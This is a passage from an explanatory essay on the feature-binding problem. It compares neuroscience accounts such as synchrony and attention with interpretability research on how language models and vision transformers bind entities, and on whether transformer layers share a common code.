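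In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) argue that the brain does not bind features this way. They object that synchrony would only signal which features belong together, after some other process had worked it out. They also ask which neurons would read the signal. A neuron that responds only when a particular group of others fires together is a conjunction unit, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. This second objection seems weaker against the arrow code itself, since a general mechanism could compare any two timings, but it is fair to ask what that mechanism is in the brain.

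Shadlen and Movshon's objection that spikes often coincide by chance is harder to answer. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs that each fire ten times a second at random, and it responds when four spikes arrive within five milliseconds. This will happen by accident about once a second, which is rare enough for a coincidence to be a useful signal. But a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends, so nearly every spike arrives together with others. A narrower time window would help, but Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons could be so precise. The number of groups that synchrony could keep separate is also small. One cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, which leaves room for two to five groups if neurons keep time to within 5 or 10 milliseconds.

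The experimental support was also thin. In the best-known result, neurons at two sites in anaesthetised cats fired together most when one long bar covered both their receptive fields (the parts of the visual field they respond to), but the original report showed only two such cases. Lamme and Spekreijse (1998) tested monkeys judging a figure against a background, and found no more synchrony between neurons responding to the same region than between neurons responding to different regions. Palanca and DeAngelis found a similar result with partly hidden objects in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005). People do group things that flicker together, as the theory suggests, but Shadlen and Movshon replied that timing could be a cue for grouping, like colour, without being the brain's code for it. They conceded that nobody had yet run the decisive experiment, in which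 an animal reports which parts belong together while researchers record from the relevant neurons.

### Attention and its failures

The psychologist Anne Treisman thought that the brain binds features by attending to one place at a time and joining whatever it finds there. With too little time or attention, it should sometimes join features wrongly. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) gives the example of a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase. Someone who made such a mistake might see a green rose in a red vase. If people do make these mistakes, human vision sometimes suffers from a version of the superposition catastrophe.

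*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of the 1982 experiments. Participants briefly saw four coloured shapes with a black digit on either side. A marker then showed which shape to describe, but they had to report the digits first. They named features from the wrong shape more often than features that had not appeared at all, which suggests they were not just guessing. The effect disappeared when they had no digits to report.

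This control for guessing depends on the number of options. In Henderson and McClelland's own experiments, letters came in four possible colours, and each display contained a target letter and a distractor in different colours. Someone who guessed the target's colour would name the distractor's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. So if participants name an absent colour 20 times, guessing should also lead them to name the distractor's colour about 10 times. Only distractor-colour errors beyond those 10 count as illusory conjunctions.

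The claim that inattention causes the errors is more doubtful. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, object that the 1982 conditions also differed in how long the display lasted, how soon people reported the shape and whether they knew where to look. Many later experiments placed the items close together, and the errors then persisted even when the display lasted 15 seconds. Henderson and McClelland attribute most of these cases to crowding, the difficulty of making out an item with close neighbours.

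Errors did occur between items too far apart for crowding. Treisman's theory predicts these errors when both letters lie in the region over which people have spread their attention, but the distractor's position hardly mattered. The errors were common when the target lay close to one of the digits, on the side nearer the centre of the screen. Forgetting can't fully explain them, because some remained when people reported the letter before the digits. People do seem to assign features to the wrong objects, but the evidence that attention normally joins features to objects is less secure.

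### Is the problem well posed?

In 2012 the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo argued that the feature-binding problem is ill-posed. Scholte and de Haan develop this objection in *Beyond binding* (2025), arguing that the brain never separates the features and so has nothing to put back together. They trace the problem to the view that the visual cortex consists of specialised modules for colour, motion and so on, and they think that natural vision may need no special binding mechanism. They add that features in natural scenes are strongly correlated. If a scene contains yellow, red, a banana and a tomato, a person can usually guess which object is which colour.

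Correlation makes the problem smaller. If one of our two pictures occurs nine times as often as the other, the uncertainty about the pairing falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. But a network that relied on the correlation would be wrong about every instance of the rarer picture, whereas people can usually recognise a blue banana. As for the claim about modules, if neurons respond to colour and shape together from the start, the brain is using conjunction units for at least some combinations, which is one solution to the problem and has the usual drawbacks.

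In *The binding problem lives on* (2012), a reply to Di Lollo, Jeremy Wolfe accepts that feedback from higher visual areas to lower ones is probably important. He thinks the feedback may just be what attention looks like in the brain. Vision has limited capacity, and without attention people know little about which features belong to which objects, so binding still needs to be explained.

Di Lollo's objection is strongest as a warning about the term "binding problem", which researchers have used for joining colour to shape, sound to sight, and variables to their values in reasoning. There is no reason to expect one mechanism behind all of these. Huang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining binding relative to chosen lists of features and objects, so "human" can be a feature in one analysis and an object in another. Once the lists are fixed, the amount of pairing information in a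 representation is well defined, but the definition doesn't determine which lists a brain or a network uses.

### Does binding need a central store?

A process that names the colour of the square needs access to both the colour and the shape, but features can be combined in different places for different purposes. Shadlen and Movshon suggest that the circuits that guide the hand towards an object may bind its features separately from the circuits that identify it. A person could then pick up a cup by its handle and recognise it as a cup without a store shared by both sets of circuits.

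The pairing need not be present in any single part of a network. Suppose one unit holds a random 0 or 1. A second unit copies it if the picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and holds the opposite value if it shows a red circle and a blue square. Neither unit alone carries any information about the picture, but together they determine which of the two pictures was shown. The network can use this information only if some process reads both units.

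A central store can exist without binding. If a network broadcast the summed vector (1, 1, 1, 1) to all its processes, they would share the same contents, but none could recover which shape was red. Binding requires only that the processes that need a relation can recover it, whether or not they do so from a common store.

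## How trained networks keep track of what belongs to what

A language model that has read "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." can tell us where Bob lives, so its activations must record which person goes with which city. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the mechanism the model had learned in training to do this. They concluded that the model marks each name and its city with matching labels, which they call binding IDs.

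### Matching labels

The labels depend on which pair came first, whatever the words are. Alice and Paris get label 0, and Bob and Rome get label 1. If the text had started with Carol in Oslo, Carol and Oslo would have got label 0. Each label is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word, so the activations at the four token positions are roughly:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Alice} + b_0 \qquad & \text{Paris} + c_0 \\
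\text{Bob} + b_1 \qquad & \text{Rome} + c_1
\end{aligned}$$

The labels for names (*b*) and cities (*c*) need not be similar, as long as the model pairs *b*₁ with *c*₁. When the question mentions Bob, the model finds the city whose label is paired with Bob's and answers Rome.

If the model added all eight terms into one vector, the superposition catastrophe would return. The code works only because the four sums stay at separate token positions, so Paris shares a vector with *c*₀ and Rome shares one with *c*₁.

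Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, using texts about people who live in the capitals of various countries. Over 500 samples, they averaged the activations for the second country in each text and subtracted the average for the first. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two labels. In our example, adding this difference at Paris and subtracting it at Rome would swap the labels without changing the words. The model's answer should then be that Bob lives in Paris.

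| Intervention | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the labels on the places | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the labels on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy fell almost to zero, which means that the model nearly always gave the other person's city. If the intervention had only made the model pick between the two cities at random, accuracy would have been about 50%. Exchanging both sets of labels made them match again, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is very clean evidence for binding, because the intervention changed only the pairing and the answers changed accordingly.

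The labels also work outside the task they came from. With three people in the text, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then inserted labels measured on other tasks. Labels from sentences about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71% and labels from a task about fruit to 80%, compared with 88% for the original task's own labels. Labels from short biographies raised it to only 47%. The model therefore seems to reuse a format for binding across some tasks, but Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where it bound the words in a different way. They found the labels in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families.

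### Longer lists

With only two or three pairs, a label could simply mean "first" or "second". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews later work that interprets the labels this way and calls them order IDs. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the answers hardly changed when they altered the position signals so that two names appeared to have changed places in the text. This result is compatible with order IDs if the vector at Bob already encodes "second", because changing the vector's apparent position would not erase that label.

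Order is a poor guide to longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to twenty groups. It found that the models combine the order of the groups with two other mechanisms, which it calls lexical and reflexive. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Alice", which the model can look up in the list. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

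To separate the three, they copied activations between two runs of a model. Adapted to our cities, the first run has Alice in Paris, Bob in Rome, Carol in Oslo and Dan in Cairo, and asks about Dan. The second run has Bob in Paris, Alice in Oslo, Carol in Rome and Dan in Cairo, and asks about Alice. Just before the model retrieves its answer in the first run, we replace the activation vector at the last token with the one from the second run. Each possible clue now leads to a different city:

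| What the copied vector contributes | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| "The second group" | Rome |
| "Alice" | Paris |
| A pointer to Oslo | Oslo |
| Nothing that matters | Cairo |

In Gemma 2 2B, with twenty groups, order was almost the only thing that determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right place, as if the copied vector carried only an approximate position.

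The pointer is needed for questions such as who lives in Rome. "Bob" comes before "Rome" in the text, and attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the vector at "Bob" cannot contain Rome, and looking up "Rome" among the names would fail. The model can still go to the token "Rome", pick up a pointer to Bob there, and follow it. As this predicts, the pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical clue mattered most when the answer came last. To test whether the "pointer" was just the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer that did not occur in the first run's list. The model did not produce that word, as we would expect if the copied vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did produce it.

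They then fitted a formula for the score of each group *i* in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the place *i*_P that the order clue indicates, and its width σ changes along the list. The other two terms add spikes at the group containing the queried word and the group containing the pointer's target. Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the heights of the spikes depend on where in the list they fall. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula's match with Gemma 2 2B was 0.95. Using order alone, treated as an exact place, scored 0.44. This is worse than the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability, because an exact place puts all the probability on one group, and in the middle of the list that group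 was usually wrong.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the order clue almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical clue weakened. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) continues this work by comparing how much models that encode token positions in different ways rely on order rather than on the other two clues.

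A label for each person is also not enough when a text contains several facts about each one. If Bob lives in Rome and works in Milan, both cities are tied to Bob, and the model still has to distinguish where he lives from where he works. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a roughly grid-like arrangement of activations in which each cell stands for one entity and one relation, such as the second person and the first relation. The model uses the matching cell to find the answer. This scheme is richer than Feng and Steinhardt's, but the cells still hold indices and do not depend on the particular names.

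### Two people on one token

So far each name and city has had its own token, and attention has joined them when a question required it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found little sign that the model also keeps a running summary of who is who. Its test described two items, each with a real colour and a different colour in a painting. A probe on one item's token decoded that item's colours only slightly better than the other's, by a margin of 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. After about 16 sentences of filler, the margin was close to zero. The paper concludes that the model rereads the original words when it needs them. A weak probe could also explain the small margin, but rereading fits the other experiments well.

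A single token sometimes holds information about more than one entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description hinted at one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. At the full stops, a probe could recover the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. The two traits occupied separate "slots", in that the direction for "the current character is patient" was nearly unrelated to the direction for "the previous character was patient" (the weights correlated at 0.11).

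But the model used the slots for different things. The previous-character slot helped the model work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbours had conflicting traits. It did not help with questions like "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though a probe could read the answer from it. For those questions, the model used the tokens that first mentioned the tall character.

This restriction usually doesn't matter, since the earlier tokens are still available. Bogdan and Lindsey devised sentences where it should matter: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, a model should answer "drinks". The word "food" completes two statements, one about Alice and one about Bob, so the model has to attach both to that token or the full stop after it. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled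 with this, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it. These two may have learned to use the second slot more fully or found a way around the restriction.

### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. A dog might cover forty patches, so the network has to group those patches before it can bind "brown" to "dog". Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict from the activation vectors of two patches whether they belonged to the same object. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. Since most pairs of patches belong to different objects, always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy.

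| Model | What it learned to do in training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give consistent outputs for altered views of one image | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images to captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% |

DINOv2 closes almost two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and MAE closes about one-seventh. These models have much the same architecture, so the difference suggests that training matters a lot.

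Li and colleagues found that a probe was much better at detecting whether two patches belong to the same object if it could multiply their vectors together than if it scored each patch and added the scores. They take this as a sign that the network represents the relation in a quadratic form, but the result may have more to do with the probes. Suppose patches A and A′ lie on one object and B and B′ on another. An adding probe has to put the scores A + A′ and B + B′ above its threshold and A + B and A′ + B′ below it. This is impossible however the network encodes the patches, because both pairs of sums have the same total. The result does show that the information is in a convenient form for attention, which also compares vectors by multiplying them.

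It is less clear whether the network uses this information. In the middle layers, attention between patches was somewhat stronger when the probe judged them to be on the same object, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each vector that the probe relied on among the patches, a standard score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2 did worse at its own training task. When they inserted the correct grouping instead, the score rose to 37.0%. They do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance, and they acknowledge that the probe may not fully separate binding from other information in the vector.

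The grouping also changes across the network's layers. For a picture of three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars from one another, while later layers increasingly grouped them all together.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, argues that even the middle-layer signal is mostly local. On the largest objects, a probe of DINOv3 gave two patches a 74% probability of belonging together when they were less than three patches apart, but 50% when they were more than 22 apart. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than objects of different classes, such as a chair and a table. Singal notes that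 some decline with distance is expected because nearby patches look alike.

Local links might be enough for many purposes. If each patch on a train is linked to the next, a later process could follow the chain from one end of the train to the other. But the chain breaks when something splits the object into separate regions, as a tree in front of a deer can. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the probe did link such regions, so the signal isn't purely local. Still, if the network kept a single record for each object, we wouldn't expect the signal to be weaker between distant parts. In this respect, the patches behave more like loosely linked pieces than like parts of a single record.

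### The summary and the patches

Many vision transformers also have a token that belongs to no patch and summarises the whole image. If the network combines information about the whole scene anywhere, this token seems a likely place. Huang and colleagues measure binding as the number of bits a representation carries about which objects are present, and they used this measure to compare the summary token with the patch tokens in DINOv2-Large. For each image, they picked six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random positions without overlap. The test images used sets of colours and shapes that were not in the probes' training data.

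| What the probe had to find | Total | From the summary token | From all the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colours and shapes occur | 7.0 bits | 5.7 bits | 5.8 bits |
| Which objects occur | 39.9 bits | 19.4 bits | 36.8 bits |

The summary token is almost as good as the patches at showing which colours and shapes are in the picture, but it carries less than half of the information about which objects are present, compared with 92.2% for the patches. The lost information is mainly about which colour goes with which shape.

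Huang and colleagues read the patches with an attention probe. For each possible object, such as a red square, the probe learns a query vector, compares it with every patch, and averages the patches, giving the most weight to the best matches. A final step decides whether the object is present. When it was, the greatest weight nearly always fell on a patch of that object. The probe does roughly what a later layer of a transformer could do, so it is a fairer test than a probe that requires all the information to be in one place.

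But the objects did not overlap, so a patch on the red square contains red and an edge of a square but nothing of the blue circle. Location therefore already provides much of the binding before the network processes the image. No two objects in these images were identical either, so the network never had to keep two red squares apart, as the upper layers of DINOv2 had trouble doing with the cars. Scores were lower for harder scenes. In a version with computer-generated solids, where the probe had the summary token and the average of the patches, conditional binding information (what remains after subtracting information about features) fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and the solids hid more of each other.

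A single vector can also bind the features of several objects. The summary token holds 19.4 bits about the objects, far more than the colours and shapes alone could supply. A probe that multiplied a colour reading by a shape reading, and used the same colour reading for every red object, recovered most of this information, so the summary token may contain something like Smolensky's tensor product. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) studies models that turn a whole scene into one vector, and finds that these vectors break down into a sum of parts for objects and parts for concepts. When concepts appeared in new combinations, models trained on little data recognised the concepts but not the objects, while models trained on more data recognised both. The networks described here, however, keep a more complete record spread over many vectors.

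### Mistakes in crowded scenes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, often lose track of what belongs to what. Huang and colleagues describe two findings from 2024. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell and colleagues asked a model to describe scenes in which some objects shared features with others. The descriptions got steadily worse as the scenes included more sets of three such objects. Performance declined similarly on counting, visual search and analogy tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked models to describe one cell of a grid puzzle, and one model reported "a triangle with an X inside", which combined shapes from two neighbouring cells. Cutting the grid into separate images greatly reduced such errors.

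These errors resemble the illusory conjunctions that people report. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, still describe failures on scenes with several objects as persistent. They study models that point to each object by giving its coordinates before describing it. After fine-tuning to do this, the models stopped making binding errors and could handle new combinations of features. This remedy is close to Treisman's idea of attending to one place at a time. The 2024 results are little evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Two models passed Bogdan and Lindsey's test, which suggests that at least some binding failures in text have gone away.

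A sceptic could say these mistakes show that the networks lack a single integrated store for the scene. A system with such a store would join the red to the square once and use the result for every later question. A network that has to find the red and the square again for each question can pick up the colour of one object and the shape of its neighbour, and it has more chances to do so as the scene fills up. On this view, the network has information about the objects spread over hundreds of patches but never combines it into a representation of the whole scene.

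But crowding doesn't distinguish very well between the two designs. A central store with room for four objects would also fail on a scene with ten, and people make similar mistakes, whether or not their brains have such a store. The mistakes might also come from misreading a correct record. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models keep track of objects with spatial indices, which mark where an object is regardless of its appearance. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices. That suggests the models have trouble finding the right object, which would explain why pointing helps.

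*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model's accuracy falls on longer lists of text, the fall can't show whether the model has lost a pairing or failed to retrieve it. Finding the pairing with a decoder doesn't settle this either, because the model may not use what the decoder finds. The paper proposes swapping one entity's marker and predicting exactly which answer will change. For images, it would help to check whether the model's patches still carry the right pairing when it describes a red square as blue. If they do, an intervention that directs attention to the right patch should correct the answer.

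The two slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found are better evidence against a single shared space. A simple probe could read the previous character's trait from the current token, but the model could not use it there to answer a direct question. If every process could draw on one common record of the story, it should not matter which slot held the trait. The older models usually got around this by attending to earlier tokens. This works for binding, but it fails when one token has to carry two complete statements.

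## Whether a transformer's layers share one medium and one code

A transformer's layers share one medium at each token position, the residual stream, and how much information a token can carry depends on that stream. The layers may also share a code, so that "plural" has the same direction at an early layer as at a late one, but this depends on what the model learned in training.

### Adding to one vector

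A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. Each layer then has two components that add their output to the stream: attention, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary units that works on each position separately. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{attention}(h) + \text{MLP}(h)$$

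Pythia models work this way, according to *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024). GPT-2, Phi and Llama models run attention first, so their MLP receives *h* + attention(*h*). The formula also leaves out a rescaling step before each component. In either design, the stream at any layer is the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream does no computing of its own, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel.

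Few components use the whole stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently, and each head often reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have thousands. If one component writes a number *x* along the direction (1, 0), a later component that takes the dot product with (1, 0) receives all of *x*, one that uses (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.6*x*, and one that uses (0, 1) receives nothing. In a real model, the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later one's input weights takes the place of the dot product. Elhage and colleagues call this product "virtual weights" because it works like a direct connection between the two components. Two components can exchange results in a part of the stream that the others ignore. The stream is still a shared medium, since training could have connected any later component to that part, but a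 result in it need not affect every later layer.

The stream has too few dimensions for every head and MLP unit to have its own. With 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads could each write 128 numbers without overlapping, but a large model has far more heads than that. Each MLP also typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 layers, 25 MLPs have written to the stream, with a total of 100 units for every dimension. The units therefore have to share directions, as the three features in the triangle did. Whatever a layer writes also stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units and heads do this, by reading a direction and writing back its negative.

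To bring content from earlier positions to position *i*, an attention head adds the following vector to the stream there:

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_j$$

The weights *A*ᵢⱼ add up to 1 and determine how much the head reads from each position *j*. The matrix *W*_V determines what it reads, and *W*_O determines where in the stream it writes the result. If a head at the end of a question about Bob puts nearly all its weight on "Rome", it copies at most 128 dimensions of the vector there.

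The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so that vector must eventually contain the information that determines the word. But no vector has to hold the whole input, since the model can retrieve facts from earlier positions when they become relevant.

### When a concept changes direction

The network in the earlier example moves "plural" from the first of two numbers to the second. Layer 10 could do this by adding (−1, 1) to (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). Later layers may work well with the new direction, but a decoder that reads the first number no longer detects "plural".

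If layer 10 had added only (0, 1), the vector would have become (1, 1), and the old decoder would still have worked. Changing the code therefore takes an extra operation, because a layer has to cancel the old copy as well as write a new one. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist made a similar point in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. A layer that adds nothing leaves every concept where it was, so a concept keeps its direction by default. Training also usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ten changes of 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the penalty, while a single change of 1 adds 1.

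This is a reason to expect gradual change, but small changes can add up to a large one. If each of 30 layers rotated the direction representing "plural" a further three degrees, neighbouring layers would have almost the same code, yet the final direction would be at right angles to the original.

Nostalgebraist's post introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to vectors from lower layers, and tried it on GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers, and its decoding step scores each of 50,257 tokens. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the middle layers often came close to the final answer. For example, given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed the ending "oreceptor" at an earlier layer, while the model's final prediction was "oregressive".

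Other models did worse on this test. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. The lens also systematically favoured some words. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with a difference of 0.0068 bits between a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger.

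A constant offset can cause this kind of bias without any change of direction. Suppose an early layer stores 3 for plural and 1 for singular, later layers always subtract 2, and the final decoder reads positive numbers as plural. At the early layer, the decoder would call both words plural. Belrose and colleagues' method, the tuned lens, corrects for offsets and changes of direction together. For each layer ℓ it learns a matrix *A*_ℓ and a constant vector *b*_ℓ, and it decodes

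$$A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$$

in place of *h*_ℓ. It uses the same *A*_ℓ and *b*_ℓ for every input, and training adjusts them until the decoded predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens in every model family they tested. A translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually did only modestly worse at nearby layers. They also compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each number in the stream varies and which numbers vary together. The less similar these matrices were for two layers, the worse a translator transferred between them (rank correlation −0.78). This is roughly what we would expect if the code changes a little at each layer.

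But a matrix can make predictions as well as translate. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", using only the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. The tuned lens could likewise produce "Obama" from an early vector that contains only "Barack", so some of its success may come from predictions the model has not yet made. Belrose and colleagues found, however, that the directions with the most effect on the lens's output also tended to have the most effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. This shows that the lens uses information the model also relies on, though the model may not yet have turned it into a prediction.

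The tuned lens can also miss content that the model uses on the way to its answer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, reports its own small experiment on Gemma 3 4B with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the average effect of the later layers, "spiders" appeared at layer 21. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it is likely to show "eight" without first showing "spider". A single example is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the logit lens can reveal a concept several layers after it arises.

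### Skipping and shuffling layers

We can also test for a common code by skipping a layer, so that the next layer receives input from an earlier one than usual. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried this with individual layers throughout Llama2-7B, without retraining the model. For example, they gave layer 6 the output of layer 4 instead of layer 5. Skipping a middle layer did little harm, but skipping an early one was catastrophic.

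Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token, though changes near the first or last layers did more damage. Removing the first layer ruined every model's performance. Lad and colleagues think this layer belongs with the initial lookup table, because it converts the token's original vector into the form the rest of the model uses. A 2025 revision of their paper added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and described the same broad division between the middle layers and those at either end.

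Skipping one layer is a weak test of whether layers share a code, however. If layer 5 adds a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to a stream of length 1, the streams before and after it have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Skipping layer 5 therefore barely changes layer 6's input, even if layer 5's contribution uses a code that only layer 9 can read.

Sun and colleagues also tried harsher changes on larger blocks of middle layers:

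| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Run them in random order | Less harm than skipping them |
| Run them in reverse order | Less harm than skipping them, but more than random order |
| Run them side by side and average their outputs | Less harm than skipping them, except on mathematics |
| Do this three times in a row | Among the least harmful changes |
| Replace them all with copies of the central layer | The worst result of all |

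The shuffling result is better evidence for a common code. If layer 10 moved "plural" to a new direction and layer 20 could detect it only there, layer 20 would be useless when it ran before layer 10. Since shuffling did less harm than skipping, the displaced layers must still have been useful. The result for the copies shows that the middle layers aren't interchangeable, so they seem to do different work on vectors in a similar format.

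Averaging the outputs of layers run side by side shrinks each layer's contribution, which complicates the results. If five layers receive *h* and add *u*₁ to *u*₅, the average of their outputs is *h* + (*u*₁ + … + *u*₅)/5, so each contributes a fifth of its usual amount. Running the block five times would restore roughly the full amount, which may partly explain why the best number of repetitions rose with the number of layers in the block. Sun and colleagues give a different explanation, which could also hold. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have supplied the right input, as a painter of wheels might wait until someone has painted a car.

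Changing the order of the layers reduced performance most on arithmetic. Asked for the cost of three sets of clothes, Llama2-7B with some layers run in parallel set up the calculation correctly but gave 42 × 3 as 142. A layer may fail in such cases because it can't use its input in the form it receives, or because the number it needs hasn't been computed yet. Only the first explanation would count against a common code, and the benchmark scores don't distinguish between the two. Reordering also reduced performance more in Pythia-6.9B than in Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B.

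### What similarity scores miss

Sun and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between the streams at different layers. The 40 layers of Llama2-13B fell into a few groups: the first layer, the next three, a large middle block, and the last one or two. They take this to suggest that the middle layers share a space, though they rely more on how well the grouping matches the skipping results. Lad and colleagues found similar groups in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves.

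To calculate the simplest version of CKA, we run *n* inputs through the network and subtract the average vector at each of the two layers. For each layer we then take the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an *n* × *n* table showing which inputs the layer treats as alike. If the tables are *K* and *L*, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

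It is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose an early layer represents a plural word as (1, 0) and a singular word as (−1, 0), while a later layer uses (0, 1) and (0, −1). At both layers, each word has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other, so CKA is 1. But a decoder trained on the early layer reads only the first coordinate, and at the later layer it gets 0 for both words. CKA is designed to ignore rotations, so it can compare two networks whose coordinates are unrelated, but it can't show that two layers share a code.

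Other scores fail in other ways:

| Change between the layers | Cosine similarity | CKA | Covariance similarity | Does the old decoder work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept moves from the first number to the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| The same, with a third number that is always 10 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | No |
| A feature disappears beside one ten times stronger | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | Not for the lost feature |

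Real models have something similar to the constant in the second row, because their streams often contain a few numbers far larger or more variable than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that two such dimensions dominated the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B, and they could see the steady drift between layers only after removing those dimensions. High cosine similarity across the middle layers could therefore partly reflect a few large numbers that have little to do with what the text means.

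A low score is hard to interpret too, because layers differ in what they represent as well as how they represent it. Lad and colleagues think that early layers join tokens into words and names, middle layers build up features of the text, and later layers turn these into predictions and remove what is no longer needed. In their tests, a linear probe best distinguished the two meanings of a word like "bank" in the middle layers. If a late layer has dropped that meaning, its vectors will differ from those in the middle layers even if both encode the content they share in the same way.

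The shuffling experiments and the transfer of translators between nearby layers are more informative than any of these scores, because they test whether something fitted to one layer still works at another. They suggest that the middle layers use similar codes that change gradually with depth, and that the code changes more abruptly near the first and last layers. They don't show that every concept follows this pattern. To test that, we would have to take a concept's direction from one layer, use it in a swap at another, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

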